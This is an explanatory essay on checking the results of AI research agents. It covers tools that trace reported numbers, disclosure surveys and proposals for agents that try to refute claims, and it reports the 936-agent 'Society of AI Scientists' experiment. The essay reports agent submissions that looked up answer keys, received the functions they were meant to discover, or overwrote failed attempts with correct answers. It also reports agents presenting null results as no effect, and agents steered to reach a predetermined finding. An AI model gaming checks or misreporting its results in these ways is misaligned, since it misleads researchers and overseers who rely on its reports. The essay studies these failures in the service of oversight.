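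Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor test. It accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file. It tries slightly different numbers as decoys, and certifies the reported number only if its labels match well and no decoy matches as well. Annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certificates. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were supported too. A missing certificate is a reason to check the number, but it isn't evidence of misconduct.

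Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised nearly all the supported numbers, more than the program did. But it also accepted 36 percent of the unsupported ones, compared with 13 percent for the program. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were supported.

On average, the program certified 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8 and 17 percent for each of the other seven agents. Opus 5.5 was among those seven, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge checks only two or three points about traceability per paper, so it may have examined little beyond the headline results.

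Even a perfectly traced number can come from a faulty experiment. In *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) summarises a World Bank audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The auditors found 85 percent of them computationally reproducible, yet 26 contained substantive coding errors. Only about 17 articles were not reproducible, so at least nine of the 26 with errors were, and rerunning their code would repeat those errors.

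### What existing systems disclose

Few research agents come with a record like this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, screened 125 candidate works and coded 26 from their full text. Two were a study and a position paper, and the other 24 were systems that somebody could run. For each, they recorded the research stages it automates, its degree of autonomy, how its developers evaluated it, what they released, where people step in, how it checks novelty, and whether the developers explain how they selected results. They then turned their findings into a checklist for reviewers:

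| Disclosure | Minimum evidence | Share of the 24 systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points where people step in | A list of them | 88% |
| Code | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Selection of results | The number of attempts and the rule | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | Enough to rerun the experiment | 38% |
| Novelty check | The method, with a sample checked independently | 38% |
| Baseline | Its source and tuning budget | Not measured |
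| Reviewer | Separate from the system that made the claim | Not measured |
| Hypotheses | A preregistration with a timestamp | Not measured |

The shares count what developers disclosed. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

The 38 percent figure for seeds and traces counts them as one item, but their full table shows that only three of the 24 systems released seeds. The 38 percent figure for novelty checks is low partly because it includes systems that have no ideas to check, such as SWE-agent, which only writes and runs code. Of the ten systems that generate ideas, seven report a novelty check. All seven rely on an automated literature search, and none reports independent evidence that its check is reliable.

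One person coded all the systems in the survey, and a second recoded ten of them on four points. They agreed on 90 percent of the codes for released artifacts, 60 percent for novelty checks, 60 percent for selection and 50 percent for autonomy. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the last three as rough indications. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which seldom mention seeds or selection rules, so the disagreement may partly reflect what each coder had read. The 90 percent agreement doesn't confirm that the first coder read the full texts correctly, because the second coder hadn't read them.

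The survey also found nine systems that feed their results back into the next experiment. In seven, an internal signal such as a benchmark score guides that feedback, and for one the released material doesn't show how the feedback works. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates research agents built on language models, relied on an outside check. It used physical measurements to choose the next experiment.

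### Setting an agent to refute the claim

A record shows what an agent did, but somebody still has to look for the experiments it should have run. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes giving this job to agents. Before publication, an agent would look for other explanations of its result and run the checks most likely to disprove its conclusion. The published paper would include the best attempt at refutation, and journals would encourage reviewers to use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

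They argue that scientists have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but each extra check delayed the paper. If an agent can produce analyses with almost no effort, it can try to refute them just as easily, and skipping that step becomes hard to excuse.

To show the need for this, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both did so with defensible methods. The first agent estimated that an extra 10 units of vitamin D are associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95 percent interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported an effect of almost zero.

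The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent gave its estimate per single unit. Per 10 units, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had done a less precise analysis and presented the result as showing no link. An agent whose job is to refute claims could dismiss a sound claim in the same way, by choosing a weak test and reporting that the effect had disappeared. A refutation therefore needs a threshold set in advance and enough runs, just like the original experiment.

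Fa and Culjak focus mainly on fields such as medicine, where an agent can usually only reanalyse existing data. They cite POPPER, an agent system that designs a series of tests to falsify a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it also uses only stored data. In machine learning, a refuting agent can run new experiments. In the running example, it could start by running any planned comparison that the first agent left out, then test both systems on new questions.

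### When the critic shares the blind spots

Fa and Culjak would let the same agent act as author and critic, which is the weakest part of their proposal. Suppose an agent overlooks data leakage in 30 of every 100 projects that have it. If a critic also misses 30 percent of cases, independently of the first agent, nine would go undetected. But a critic built on the same model might miss 80 percent of the cases the first agent missed, leaving 24 undetected.

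Adding a review by a different model helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the same model plus one by another model found 56.7 percent of planted errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent. A lightweight second model offered no advantage. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), several models together caught 83.3 percent of planted errors, and the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6 percent. Part of that gain comes from having more reviews, which also produce more false alarms.

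Models from different companies can still fail at the same task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, review pairs of programs written for the same request, one correct and one wrong. The lenient models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. No model judged both programs correctly in more than 19 percent of pairs. The requests were for ordinary programs, not experiments, but a critic that can't recognise a wrong program is unlikely to notice a component that never runs.

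A person can test for some of these blind spots by planting a fault in a copy of the project. For example, they could add a page of answers to the document collection and see whether the refuting agent finds it. If the agent misses this leak, its failure to find one in the original project is very weak evidence that there isn't one. The test covers only faults the person thought to plant, so it can't reveal a blind spot they share with the agent.

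### The 936-study experiment

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the largest test of agents checking one another. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and wrote 936 studies. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). Most of the experiments trained or examined small open language models, so other agents could check the experiments by running code.

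The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, or about 2,050 per study. When agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, they reproduced every one they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before their studies came out, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6 percent of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests that the agents were not hiding their failures.

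However, a ledger can't stop an agent from misreading a correct number. Of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68 percent presented the lack of a significant effect as the absence of any effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and described them as a collapse in the system's ability to improve itself.

One laboratory founded a journal whose agents handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65. Referees that saw only the text caught the hidden flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation.

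Agents that read the code did much better. While a credit outage kept the referees from working, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent and the result was no longer significant.

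A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts, which it ran on the studies' data. Criticisms labelled major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A referee's objection is therefore worth testing before accepting, and the referee's label is a poor guide to which objections matter. These counts depend on the scripts being correct, since a faulty script can also overturn a sound conclusion.

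Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's, but the evidence for this is relatively weak. Two Gemini models read only the text of agent studies and 202 human preprints, and scored the agents 2.01 points higher out of 10 for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. In the same experiment, all 21 text-only judges tested failed a simple check against scrambled text. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. This suggests that the advantage came from the replication process rather than from agents in general.

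The agents also seldom reached a validated method. Maier reports that 11 percent of their studies of continual learning (training a model on new material without losing what it learned before) proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline. The figure for human papers was 76 percent, but major conferences had already selected those papers.

### Validation as the bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) describes the same imbalance across science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by conjectures and refutations. The article argues that agents have made conjectures easy to produce, while refutations remain slow and expensive. For example, Co-Scientist, the company's agent for proposing hypotheses, suggested three existing drugs for liver scarring. Two of them worked in human liver cells, while neither of the two drugs an expert had picked did. Researchers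 still had to grow the cells and test the drugs to find out which suggestions were good.

Google DeepMind recommends more public money for experimental facilities and automated laboratories, and wants peer reviewers to be able to use agents, beginning with tasks such as detecting errors. The company has an interest in both recommendations because it develops research agents and is investing in automated laboratories. The argument about how long experiments take doesn't depend on that interest, since cells take the same time to grow whoever proposed the experiment.

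The article treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because a computer can do the validation. That is true for a formal proof or an algorithm with a reliable score, but not for most of the claims that research agents make in machine learning. The compute-matched control in the running example takes only 4,000 model calls, and the usual reason for delay is that nobody has noticed it is missing.

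AI systems can produce even correct proofs faster than people can review them. Thang Luong, who leads one of Google DeepMind's mathematics projects, warns of this problem, which he calls "proof indigestion". Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the same newsletter, describes mathematicians organising to extract a readable proof from a machine-verified one that nobody yet understands, so that they can learn why the result is true.

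### How far people can keep up

Checking every number in the ledger of the 936 studies by hand would take 32,000 hours at one minute each, or about 16 years of full-time work. Sampling takes about an hour per study. If a checker picks 59 of a study's numbers at random and all are right, the checker can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of that study's numbers are wrong. Because a study can have 2,000 correct numbers and still reach a wrong conclusion, the checker should trace the headline numbers before sampling.

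Automated checkers can now do more of the first pass. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors models detect in papers that evaluate public policies. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found 99 percent of the errors in papers with a single error, while the best models eighteen months earlier had found about 30 percent. The price of reaching a given detection rate also fell sharply.

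A checker that catches most errors doesn't save much time if it also flags sound work. In November 2026, an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked an astrophysicist to look at a few of them. The first was not an error, because the paper's claim, though perhaps generous, had evidence behind it. Durrett concludes that many of the reported errors were the model's own mistakes, and that people had spent their time correcting the AI.

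An automated checker can save work even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the checker flags 99 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the sound ones. If its rare misses are acceptable, a person has to examine only about 240 claims, of which 190 are false alarms, instead of all 1,000.

The remaining work is the hardest to speed up because a person has to decide whether the baseline was fair, whether the benchmark is too easy, and whether the claim is broader than the evidence. People can probably check the results that others intend to rely on, since most studies won't be used that way. But they can't check results fast enough when agents build on one another's work within hours. An unfair comparison could become the baseline for ten later studies before anyone opened its logs. A shared server could prevent this by requiring an independent rerun,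 with a matched baseline, before another agent may build on a result.
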